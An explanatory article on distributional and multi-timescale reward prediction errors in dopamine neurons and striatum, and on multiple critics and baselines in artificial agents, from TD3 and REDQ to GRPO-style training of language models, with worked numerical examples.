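In *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024) looked for the same signs in monkeys choosing between pictures that signalled different chances of reward. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, 41 of 213 neurons carried a reward prediction error. Some of these were consistently optimistic and others pessimistic.

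The monkeys saw two different pictures for each chance of reward. A neuron that responded to the look of the best picture rather than its value would seem optimistic with one set of pictures but not necessarily with the other. Reversal points from the two sets were correlated (R = 0.41), so at least part of the difference between neurons concerned value. As in the mice, neurons with steeper responses to positive errors had higher reversal points. The more optimistic neurons also tended to lie further forward in the region, which could help each error reach the right prediction.

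These reversal points are less direct evidence than those in dopamine neurons. Many cortical neurons fire above their resting rate for every picture, good or bad, so Muller and colleagues measured where each neuron's firing crossed its average. A neuron with a curved response to value could therefore have an unusual reversal point even if it doesn't subtract an unusual prediction.

A second set of recordings tested learning. Suppose an optimistic channel weights positive errors by 0.8 and negative errors by 0.2, a pessimistic channel has the reverse weights, and both predict 0.5, with η = 1. A reward of 1 moves their predictions to 0.9 and 0.6. If the same reward comes again, the errors are 0.1 and 0.4, so the optimistic neuron's response should shrink much more. After an omitted reward, the pessimistic neuron should adjust faster.

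Two other monkeys performed a version of the two-step task in which the values of the final pictures changed every five to nine trials. Models with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises predicted the firing of 94 error-coding neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex better than models with one rate. The imbalance between a neuron's two rates was stable across halves of the data (R = 0.62). Muller and colleagues analysed only the final outcome, where a planner and a model-free learner should have the same value estimate, so the division between those systems probably doesn't explain the differences between neurons.

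The first group of monkeys had seen the pictures thousands of times. They chose the better one on 98% of trials and showed little sign of further learning, but their neurons still signaled prediction errors after every outcome. An expected update of zero explains why the predictions did not drift, but not why single errors did not keep pushing them up and down. Muller and colleagues suggest that some later process lowers the learning rate when the environment is stable.

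They found little evidence of such channels in the other frontal regions they examined. Few neurons there carried prediction errors, so it is unclear whether the channels are absent or just hard to find.

### Two smells with the same average

*An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment comparable to the switch from a sure reward to a gamble. Mice learned that some smells signalled a sure 4 microlitres of water, others signalled either 2 or 6 at even odds, and a third kind signalled no water. With the weights used above, the channels would predict 2.8, 4 and 5.2 microlitres for the gamble, and 4, 4 and 4 for the sure reward.

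In the 2024 preprint of the study, Lowet and colleagues report recordings from 13,997 neurons in the striatum of 12 mice. Two smells signaled a sure reward, and two others signaled a gamble. Just before the water came, the pattern of activity differed more between a sure smell and a gamble smell than between two smells of the same kind. A decoder trained to tell one sure smell from one gamble smell could also distinguish the other pair, so the difference did not depend on the particular smells.

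A fixed bias in each neuron could not produce this, because a neuron that always added 1.2 microlitres to the average would predict 5.2 microlitres for both kinds of smell. The recordings therefore help to rule out a fixed bias, which would be consistent with the reversal points alone. They do not show that the mice used the information, since the mice licked about equally for the sure reward and the gamble.

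To find out whether dopamine was responsible, Lowet and colleagues destroyed much of the dopamine supply on one side of the brain in five of the mice before they learned the task. The striatum on that side still distinguished rewarded smells from unrewarded ones, but was worse at distinguishing the sure reward from the gamble. This fits the idea that dopamine errors create the separate predictions. It is less clear why the striatum still tracked the average reward. Some dopamine neurons may have survived, the healthy side may have passed on the average through the cortex, or the brain may learn averages without dopamine.

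The striatum has two main types of output neuron, D1 and D2, named after their dopamine receptors. Lowet and colleagues propose that D1 neurons learn more from positive errors and D2 neurons more from negative ones, so that D1 neurons represent the upper end of the range of rewards and D2 neurons the lower end. D2 neurons also fire less as the predicted value rises. When the gamble replaces the sure reward, the optimistic D1 prediction rises from 4 to 5.2, so D1 neurons fire more. The pessimistic D2 prediction falls from 4 to 2.8, so D2 neurons fire more too. The model therefore predicts slightly more overall activity for the gamble than for the sure reward, even though their averages are equal, and the recordings showed this difference.

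Separate imaging of the two cell types supported this division. When Lowet and colleagues switched each type on or off with light, the changes in licking also supported it, matching this model better than most of the alternatives. The weights may therefore act both in the firing of dopamine neurons and in the cells that receive the dopamine.

### Neurons that measure reward on different scales

In all of this, the channels share a target and subtract different predictions from it. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, shows that much of the same diversity could arise if the targets differ instead. Each neuron first converts the reward R into a number U between 0 and 1:

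U = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

Here σ is the reward at which U reaches one half, and n sets how sharply U rises. Neuroscientists call this divisive normalisation and have found it in vision and several other brain functions. The neuron then learns the average of U, using the same learning rate for good and bad surprises.

In the same gamble between 0 and 1, with n = 2, a neuron with σ = 0.5 converts a reward of 1 into 0.8, so it learns to predict 0.4. A neuron with σ = 2 converts the same reward into 0.2 and learns to predict 0.1. If a surprise reward of 0.5 arrives, the first neuron converts it into 0.5 and has an error of +0.1. The second converts it into about 0.06 and has an error of −0.04. The first neuron therefore looks pessimistic and the second optimistic, although each predicts the correct average on its own scale.

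Louie simulated 40 such neurons with the seven drop sizes from the mouse experiment. They reproduced the spread of reversal points and their correlation with the steepness of the responses, and the range of rewards could be decoded from their activity about as well as from that of the real neurons. The neurons need not differ in σ, because differences in the strength of their connections from the cells that signal reward would have the same effect. Louie presents this as a mechanism for distributional learning, so it is an alternative to unequal weights as the cause of the diversity, but it is compatible with the idea that the population represents a range of rewards.

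Lowet and colleagues' experiment does not separate the two causes. If the gamble replaces a sure 0.5, the expected update is −0.1 times the learning rate for Louie's first neuron and +0.04 times the learning rate for the second, so these predictions also move apart. Muller and colleagues' separate learning rates do not distinguish the causes either. Louie simulated choices by a learner with one learning rate and a curved scale, and fitting a standard model to those choices wrongly gave two rates. The same error could occur when a model is fitted to neurons' firing.

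Larger rewards would provide a better test. With fixed weights, a channel that reverses at 0.67 in a gamble between 0 and 1 should reverse at 6.7 in a gamble between 0 and 10. Louie's second neuron also reverses at 0.67 in the first gamble, but at only 1.9 in the second, so it changes from optimistic to pessimistic. The test would not distinguish the two models if σ adapted quickly to recent rewards, as Louie thinks it may.

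Efficient coding offers a more radical alternative. A neuron has a limited number of firing levels, so different neurons could be most sensitive to different reward sizes, with most of them covering the sizes that occur often. Reversal points would then vary because of how the neurons measure the reward that has just arrived, and no neuron would need to predict an unusually large or small one. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge that, in some rival accounts of the dopamine data, the neurons do not encode probabilities at all. Their recordings are hard to explain by reward measurement alone, because activity in the striatum differed between the gamble and the sure reward before any water came. But errors measured on curved scales could produce different predictions in the striatum, as they do in Louie's model.

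Distributional learning can also coexist with efficient coding. Sousa (2024) describes a form that combines them, with a code that adapts to the rewards in the environment. An experimenter could test whether the differences between dopamine neurons matter for learning by activating only the optimistic ones, as Dabney and colleagues suggest. If the neurons train separate predictions, this should change the range of rewards the animal expects and its willingness to take risks.

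### Short and long horizons

Channels can also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. Suppose a cue signals a reward of 1 four steps away, and the reward then moves to two steps away. A channel with a discount factor of 0.5 should raise the cue's value from 0.0625 to 0.25, a change of 0.1875. A channel with a discount factor of 0.99 should raise it only from about 0.96 to 0.98, a change of about 0.02. The same change in timing therefore produces a much larger prediction error in the first channel than in the second.

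A change in the reward's size has the opposite effect. If the reward stays four steps away but grows from 1 to 1.2, the first channel's value rises by only 0.0125 and the second's by 0.19.

Together, the two channels can distinguish a reward's timing from its size, which neither can do alone. A value of 0.25 in the first channel could mean a reward of 1 two steps away or a reward of 4 four steps away. The second channel's value would be 0.98 for the nearer reward and 3.84 for the later one. The optimistic and pessimistic channels converge when the reward is certain, but these two do not. They discount the future differently and so have different targets, which means both can be exactly right.

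In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) trained eight mice with four smells, each signalling water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). They analysed 50 identified dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell for the shortest delay, while others responded gradually less as the delay grew.

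The fitted discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. Water 3.75 seconds away would be worth about 2% of its full value for a neuron one standard deviation below the average, and about 38% for one that far above it. Masset and colleagues could use the pattern across the population to estimate when the water was due. For the three longer delays, but not the shortest, this estimate was better than one that assumed a single discount factor for all the neurons.

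The diversity may also explain why people and animals usually discount steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. A single discount factor takes off the same proportion at every step, but the average of the two channels above falls by about 25% over the first step and by only 17% over the two steps from the second to the fourth. Individual dopamine neurons fitted the constant-proportion rule better, so the uneven discounting could come from combining them. However, a neuron's discount factor did not predict how the mouse's licking varied with delay.

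### Do the neurons share one value?

Masset and colleagues also examined 90 dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual corridor towards water. Activity ramped up on average, and significantly so in 53 of the neurons, but it ramped down in 32.

Their explanation starts from a single value that all the neurons share. On the track in the earlier example, where a place worth 0.81 comes just before one worth 0.9, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 has no error. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 0.89 and the error is +0.08. With 0.5, the target is 0.45 and the error is −0.36. One step later, where value rises from 0.9 to 1, these two errors become +0.09 and −0.40, so the neuron with the 0.99 discount factor ramps up and the one with 0.5 ramps down.

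These errors last because the neurons pool them to train one shared value. They would vanish if each neuron subtracted a fully learned value of its own. With only two neurons sharing a value, and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99, the value of a place just before one worth 0.9 would settle at 0.67. The two errors there would be −0.22 and +0.22, which cancel, so the shared value would stop changing.

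This explanation of the ramps is in some tension with the first experiment, because it merges the values for different horizons, which the brain needs to keep separate to work out when the water is due. Masset and colleagues obtained similar fits to the ramps with separate values by assuming that the neurons share an expectation of when the reward will come. They regard the two models as extremes and a partial mixture of separate and shared values as the general case. The ramps alone therefore do not show whether each neuron subtracts its own prediction.

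A neuron's discount factor seems to be at least partly a property of the neuron itself. For 43 neurons recorded in both tasks on the same day, the discount factors estimated from each task were moderately correlated (r = 0.45, P = 0.0013), although the tasks involved quite different kinds of information.

*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of diversity in a model that learns which sizes of reward go with which delays. Suppose one cue leads equally often to a small drop soon or a large drop late, and another leads equally often to a large drop soon or a small drop late. Both cues have the same range of sizes and delays, so an animal that learned the two ranges separately would make the same predictions for both. The difference matters to a hungry animal that cannot wait, because the second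 cue offers the larger early reward.

Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in mice varied in how they discounted delay and in how they responded to reward size. The researchers could compute a map of the probable sizes and times of reward from 450 milliseconds of the neurons' activity after a cue. The times predicted by this map correlated with when the mice began to anticipate the reward, which is some evidence that the animals use such information.

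The map combines neurons recorded across many sessions. The supplement to *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* lists 43 identified neurons from six mice, with 29 from two of the animals and no more than six from any one session. A mouse has far more dopamine neurons than that available at any moment, but nobody has yet read a whole map from neurons recorded together on a single trial.

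## Separate critics in artificial agents

The prediction that an artificial agent subtracts to compute its prediction error can be read from its code, whereas neuroscientists have to infer a dopamine neuron's from firing rates. Many artificial agents have several critics, which estimate value, and a policy, which picks actions. Some critics estimate the same thing as each other, while others each estimate a different kind of reward.

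### Two critics with one target

A single critic tends to overestimate. Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and a critic's estimate of each is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is 6 three times out of four, so it averages 5.5. An agent that builds its target from the action with the highest estimate therefore sets the target too high on average, and temporal-difference learning passes the excess back to earlier states.

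Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, showed that the same thing happens when a policy learns to pick whatever actions its critic rates highly. Their remedy was an algorithm called TD3. It has two critics, which start from different random settings, and a delayed copy of each, which follows it slowly so that the target doesn't jump with every update. Training repeats these steps:

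1. The agent acts, with some random noise in its actions, and stores what happened.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps. For each one, a delayed copy of the policy picks an action in the next state, again with a little noise.
3. Both delayed critics estimate the value of that action, and the lower estimate goes into the target: r + γ × (lower estimate).
4. Each current critic moves from its own prediction towards this target.
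5. After every second update of the critics, the policy shifts towards actions that the first critic rates more highly, and each delayed copy moves 0.5% of the way towards its original.

Suppose the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.5, and the delayed critics estimate 8 and 10. The target uses the lower estimate, so it is 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5. If the current critics predicted 5 and 7, their errors are 0 and −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first critic stays at 5 and the second falls to 6.8. The gap between them narrows from 2 to 1.8 because each critic's error is calculated from its own prediction. A pooled error would change both predictions equally and leave the gap at 2.

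The critics are still far from independent. In double Q-learning, an older method, each critic's target uses the other's estimate. In the example, that would give targets of 6 and 5, and errors of +1 and −2. Fujimoto and colleagues tried a version of this and found that it still overestimated, partly because both critics learn from the same stored experience. They therefore used the lower estimate in both critics' targets. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) treats this shared target as a fundamental departure from double Q-learning.

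### What an error of zero means here

The first critic's error of zero means that its estimate matches a target the agent computed largely from its own estimates. Only the reward of 1 came from the environment. If the next state is really worth 12, the correct value is 1 + 0.5 × 12 = 7, so the second critic was right and training has started to move its estimate away from 7.

Researchers check a critic's estimates by running the policy many times and averaging the discounted rewards it receives. When Fujimoto and colleagues did this over 1,000 episodes, they found that an earlier algorithm with one critic clearly overestimated value, and that the rule that uses the lower of two estimates overestimated it much less.

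Small leftover errors can add up to a large error in a critic's values. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a critic's value equals the expected sum of discounted future rewards minus the expected sum of discounted future errors. If every step leaves an error of −0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the critic overestimates the expected return by 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10, even though each value is within 0.1 of its target.

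Taking the lower estimate can make values too low, but this is usually safer than making them too high. Underestimates spread less because the policy avoids the actions they affect, whereas overestimates make it favour those actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about soft actor-critic (SAC), which also trains two critics on one target: underestimates may slow learning, but overestimates can steer the policy towards actions that are worse than estimated.

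The benefit depends on the task. When Fujimoto and colleagues removed the lower-estimate rule from TD3, the average return of a simulated four-legged "ant" fell from 4,185 to 850. The return of a simulated "half-cheetah" rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

The policy in TD3 follows only the first critic, so the second affects behaviour indirectly, when its delayed copy supplies the lower estimate. In the example, the second critic's error of −2 does not change the estimate that the policy follows. This is a design choice. Werge, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* that SAC uses the lower of the two current estimates for the policy as well.

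Engineers still use twin critics, but they don't always take the lower of the two estimates. In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots and found that the lower estimate generally worked better than the average. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) found the reverse. Unlike the earlier agents, the later ones used layer normalisation, which stabilises training by rescaling signals inside the neural network. The right amount of pessimism seems to depend on the rest of the agent's design.

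### Larger ensembles

The minimum becomes more pessimistic as the number of critics grows. *UNIQ* (2026) gives a formula for critics whose estimates are normally distributed, in which the lowest estimate falls below their average by a multiple of their standard deviation, and the multiple grows with the number of critics. If the estimates average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of two is about 9.4 on average and the lowest of ten about 8.5. Adding critics therefore lowers the target even though the next state is no worse.

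Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, avoid this with REDQ. The algorithm has ten critics, but its target uses the lower estimate from two delayed copies picked at random for each update. All ten critics learn from that target, and the policy follows their average. Chen and colleagues prove that, if the critics' errors are independent and average zero, the target's expected bias depends on the number of critics in the minimum, not the total number. Extra critics can therefore make the average less noisy without making the target more pessimistic.

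With this design, an agent could make 20 updates for every step of experience. On four simulated tasks, it did as well as or somewhat better than a method that generates extra experience from a learned model. Chen and colleagues also argue that how unevenly the bias is spread across situations and actions matters as much as its average. If the agent undervalues every action by the same amount, it still picks the best one.

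Werge and colleagues let the agent learn how cautious to be. Their target is based on the critics' average plus κ times the critics' disagreement, which is the average difference between pairs of critics. For delayed estimates of 8 and 10, the average is 9 and the disagreement is 2. A κ of −0.5 gives 8, the same as the minimum, while 0 gives 9 and +0.5 gives 10. A second number adjusts the estimate that the policy follows in the same way. During training, the target quickly became cautious, while the policy's estimate stayed neutral or somewhat optimistic. The method beat REDQ on most of 14 tasks.

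The agent adjusts κ, which controls how cautious its estimates are, by checking whether its current estimates are usually above or below its own targets. Werge and colleagues prove that the bias disappears in a large ensemble, but only under further assumptions about the critics' errors. Without those assumptions, the agent is tuning κ to make its estimates consistent with each other, which may not bring them closer to the return.

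Yang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use neither delayed copies nor a second critic. Their agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Training pushes all values down and penalises a value only if it falls below the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If that sum is 5, a prediction of 4 is penalised and a prediction of 7 isn't, though training still pushes the 7 down. In a deterministic environment, the returns in the record also set lower limits on the values, which ties the critic to rewards that were actually received. On a standard set of tasks, the agent matched a leading method's average performance while using fewer parameters.

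### A critic for each kind of reward

Critics in an ensemble estimate the same value, so their estimates differ only because of error, while critics for different kinds of reward can give different estimates that are all correct. *VaDar* (2026) combines the two designs. It uses ten critics by default, each with a separate value for every subgoal, and takes the minimum or average across critics for each subgoal separately.

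Suppose an agent expects 1 unit of food and no harm from a place, and gets 2 units of food and 1 of harm:

| | Predicted | Received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Harm | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Total (food minus harm) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent with a single critic for the total learns nothing from this visit. With separate critics and a learning rate of 0.1, the food prediction rises to 1.1 and the harm prediction to 0.1. The predicted total, food minus harm, is still 1, so the agent's choices stay the same for now.

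The difference shows when the agent's priorities change. If it values food half as much, the place is worth 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. The old predictions would give 0.5, while critics that have finished learning give 0 at once. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) states explicitly that the weights can change without changing what each critic has to predict. An agent that predicts only the total would have to learn the new value from experience.

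Separating reward from punishment can also keep an agent from mistaking a missing reward for a punishment. Connor and Trappenberg (2013), in *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation*, consider a cue A that signals a reward and a cue X that cancels it. A single critic that adds up cue values learns +1 for A and −1 for X. It then predicts a punishment when X appears alone, although nothing bad has ever followed X.

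Connor and Trappenberg train one predictor for reward and another for punishment, and replace any negative output with zero. The cancelling cue X can then cancel the expected reward but cannot signal a punishment by itself. In simulations with 50 training examples, this gave much smaller errors when few of the examples showed a cancelling cue without the thing it cancels. The design needs both the separate predictors and the limit at zero, because two predictors that could go below zero would still treat X alone as a sign of punishment, as a single predictor does.

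### When every part is right and the sum is wrong

Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent with one value output for each part of the reward. Each output has its own target and error, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total value across outputs. In a test with fruit scattered over a grid, the agent had one output for each of ten possible fruit locations. It learned much better than a standard agent with an identical network, because how to reach one fruit is easier to learn than the value of the whole grid. The same approach reached above-human scores in the video game Ms. Pac-Man.

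The difficulty is that each target is calculated as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that part of the reward. Suppose a room has a fruit worth 1 behind each of two doors, and opening one door locks the other. The output for each fruit is 1, because its target is calculated as if the agent will open that fruit's door. Both outputs have zero error relative to their own targets, but they sum to 2, and the agent can only get 1. It would therefore choose this room over one with a certain reward of 1.5.

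*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares this rule with one in which every output assumes the same next action, the one with the highest total value. If that action is to go left, the two outputs learn 1 and 0, which correctly sum to 1. Every output can instead assume random actions. Each then predicts 0.5 in the example, and the sum is again 1. Van Seijen and colleagues got their best results on the fruit task this way, even though the rewards from random actions are a poor estimate of what a skilled agent will receive.

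### What the policy learns from several critics

Engineers now use separate critics in robots, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO changes the policy according to an action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic predicted. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much a single update can change the policy.

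A robot with several critics has to combine their advantages. In the food example, the advantages are +1 for food and −1 for harm. Their plain sum is zero, so both critics learn but the policy stays the same. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026) uses a weighted sum over three groups of rewards, which lets the engineers decide how much each group counts.

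*Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) uses separate critics for walking, handling objects and the timing of footsteps, and trains the policy on the sum of their normalised advantages. Normalising changes how much each advantage counts. If an action has a food advantage of +1 and a harm advantage of −1, the sum is zero. But if food advantages typically vary by about 2 and harm advantages by about 0.5, dividing by these amounts gives +0.5 and −2. The sum is now −1.5, so the policy learns to avoid an action that was exactly as good overall as predicted.

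Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, scale all the advantages together to avoid this. Their critic has a separate output and temporal-difference error for each reward term, and they compute a separate policy change for each term. If the change for a secondary term, such as an energy penalty, conflicts with the main task, they remove the conflicting part. The method beat PPO by 4.6% on average over 13 tasks, with larger gains where the terms conflicted more. Because the method combines separate critics with conflict removal, this result doesn't show what the critics would contribute alone.

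Directly comparing single and separate critics is difficult. Yardımcı (2026), in *Critic Architecture Matters*, trained a humanoid robot in simulation with one critic for walking and reaching, and again with two. When standing, the robot with two critics reached its targets in 6.5 time steps on average, compared with 22.6 for the robot with one. But the test held the fingers open, and the robot with one critic had moved them during training. When it could move its fingers, its time fell to 8.3 steps. The two runs also differed in their training tasks and in how they updated the policy, so Yardımcı doesn't attribute the remaining gap to the critics. An earlier humanoid study that Yardımcı cites is more informative. In that study, replacing three critics with one made the robot's hand less accurate in simulation.

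### Dopamine errors for different rewards and features

Animals might divide reward in the same way. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Reward Bases* that the brain keeps a separate cached value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and corrects each value with its own prediction error. In their model, the total value of a situation is the sum of these values, each weighted by how much the animal currently needs that reward.

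This would let a cached value do something that seemed to require a model. If a rat has stored how much salt a lever predicts, and the weight on salt changes from −1 to +1 when the rat is short of sodium, the lever becomes attractive before the rat tastes anything. Millidge and colleagues' model reproduces the salt-lever result this way. The rat still has to store that the lever predicts salt specifically, which Dayan and Berridge would already count as a simple model, so the two accounts are more similar than they seem from their labels.

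The theory predicts that some dopamine neurons should respond more to one kind of reward than to another of equal value. Millidge and colleagues found such differences between banana and juice in existing recordings, but these came from only 19 neurons in one monkey. In mice, *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports that many single dopamine neurons responded to cues for both food and water. When the mice were hungry, the average peak response was about three times as high for the food cue as for the water cue. This looks more like a shared signal scaled by need than a separate set of neurons for each reward. Millidge and colleagues also have a second version of the model, in which each neuron carries a mixture of errors and the striatum can still learn separate values. That version fits the mouse data better but is harder to refute.

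Another proposal divides the prediction by features of the situation instead of by kinds of reward. Under this proposal, different dopamine neurons compute reward prediction errors from different sets of features, such as what an animal sees or where it is. According to The Transmitter, the idea began when Ben Engelhard brought Nathaniel Daw, who had led the original two-step study, confusing recordings of dopamine neurons from mice in a complex decision task.

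Suppose a mouse takes a step, and the value it assigns to a visual cue rises by 0.3 while the value it assigns to its position falls by 0.3. Ignoring discounting, the neuron for the cue has an error of +0.3 and the neuron for position has an error of −0.3, while an error computed from the total value would be zero. If a reward then reaches both neurons, they respond to it similarly. Neurons' activity could therefore differ greatly while the mouse is deciding but be very similar when the reward comes.

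*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* offers some support for the proposal. Dopamine neurons that project to the dorsomedial striatum responded to visual features, as the proposal predicts for a region that receives visual input. But these responses could also come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, in which case they might not reflect a prediction of value.

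### Baselines for language models

When engineers train a language model through reward, the model is the policy, and its actions are the pieces of text it produces. For a mathematics question, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Engineers then need a baseline, a number to subtract from the reward.

In PPO, a learned critic supplies the baseline. If the critic predicted 0.6 and the answer is right, the advantage is +0.4, and the model becomes more likely to give that answer. Another update moves the critic's prediction towards 1. The critic can also revise its prediction partway through an answer. If the prediction rises from 0.6 to 0.8 halfway through, each half has an error of +0.2, so the model can learn how much each half helped.

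Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the critic. As *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes it, the model writes several answers to the same question, and their average reward becomes the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The table compares groups of four answers with a critic that predicted 0.6 for the question.

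| Right answers | GRPO, each right answer | GRPO, each wrong answer | Critic, each right answer | Critic, each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 | – | −0.6 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – | +0.4 | – |

The group average in GRPO is an unusual prediction because it is computed after the answers have been scored and includes the reward it is compared with. GRPO doesn't keep the average from one group to the next, so the error updates only the policy. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero, even when all four answers are correct and the model had never solved the question before. A critic that had learned from the earlier failures would give those answers a large positive advantage.

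Losing the critic's +0.4 changes single updates but not the expected update, which is the same for any fixed baseline. Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and picks the right one 90% of the time. The usual rule moves the policy less for a likely answer than for an unlikely one, so it multiplies a right answer's advantage by 0.1 and a wrong answer's by 0.9. With a baseline of 0.6, right answers contribute 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 to the average push towards the right answer and wrong ones contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.6, for a total of 0.09. With a baseline of 1, right answers contribute nothing and wrong ones contribute 0.1 × 0.9 × 1, which is also 0.09.

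GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the expected update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the strength of the push away from wrong answers and towards right ones equals the group's standard deviation. In large groups, this is 0.5 for a question that the model gets right half the time and 0.3 for one that it gets right 90% of the time. Without the division, these would be 0.25 and 0.09. GRPO therefore gives very easy and very hard questions relatively more weight than subtracting the mean alone would, though questions the model gets right half the time still get the most.

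### Groups in which every answer earns the same

When all the answers in a group get the same reward, the group uses computation but the model learns nothing about the question from it. This happens often. If the model is right 90% of the time, about 66% of groups of four answers are all right or all wrong. With eight answers per group, the figure is still 43%.

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because training automatically concentrates on questions at the edge of the model's ability. But *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* notes that groups without a signal most often contain only wrong answers, so the model learns nothing from the hard questions it most needs to learn.

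*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several ways around the problem. DAPO detects groups without a signal and samples replacements. GRESO uses a question's past rewards to predict when its answers will all earn the same reward, and skips the question before the model writes them. Both methods save or redirect computation but leave the advantage of a uniform group at zero. RL-ZVP keeps such groups and computes advantages from the model's uncertainty about each piece of text.

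*SCOPE-RL* (2026) changes the target instead. When all the answers are right, a judge scores the quality of their reasoning. If four right answers get quality scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the standard formula gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whereas scoring correctness alone would give four zeros. For some other uniform groups, the method gets a signal from differences in the length of the prefix (the opening part of an answer). The training stage that uses this signal did better than plain GRPO.

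The quality scores also carry a risk, because dividing by their standard deviation removes the size of the differences between them. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69 give almost the same advantages as the more widely spread scores. If the judge's scores differ only by chance, training still pushes the model strongly towards one right answer and away from another.
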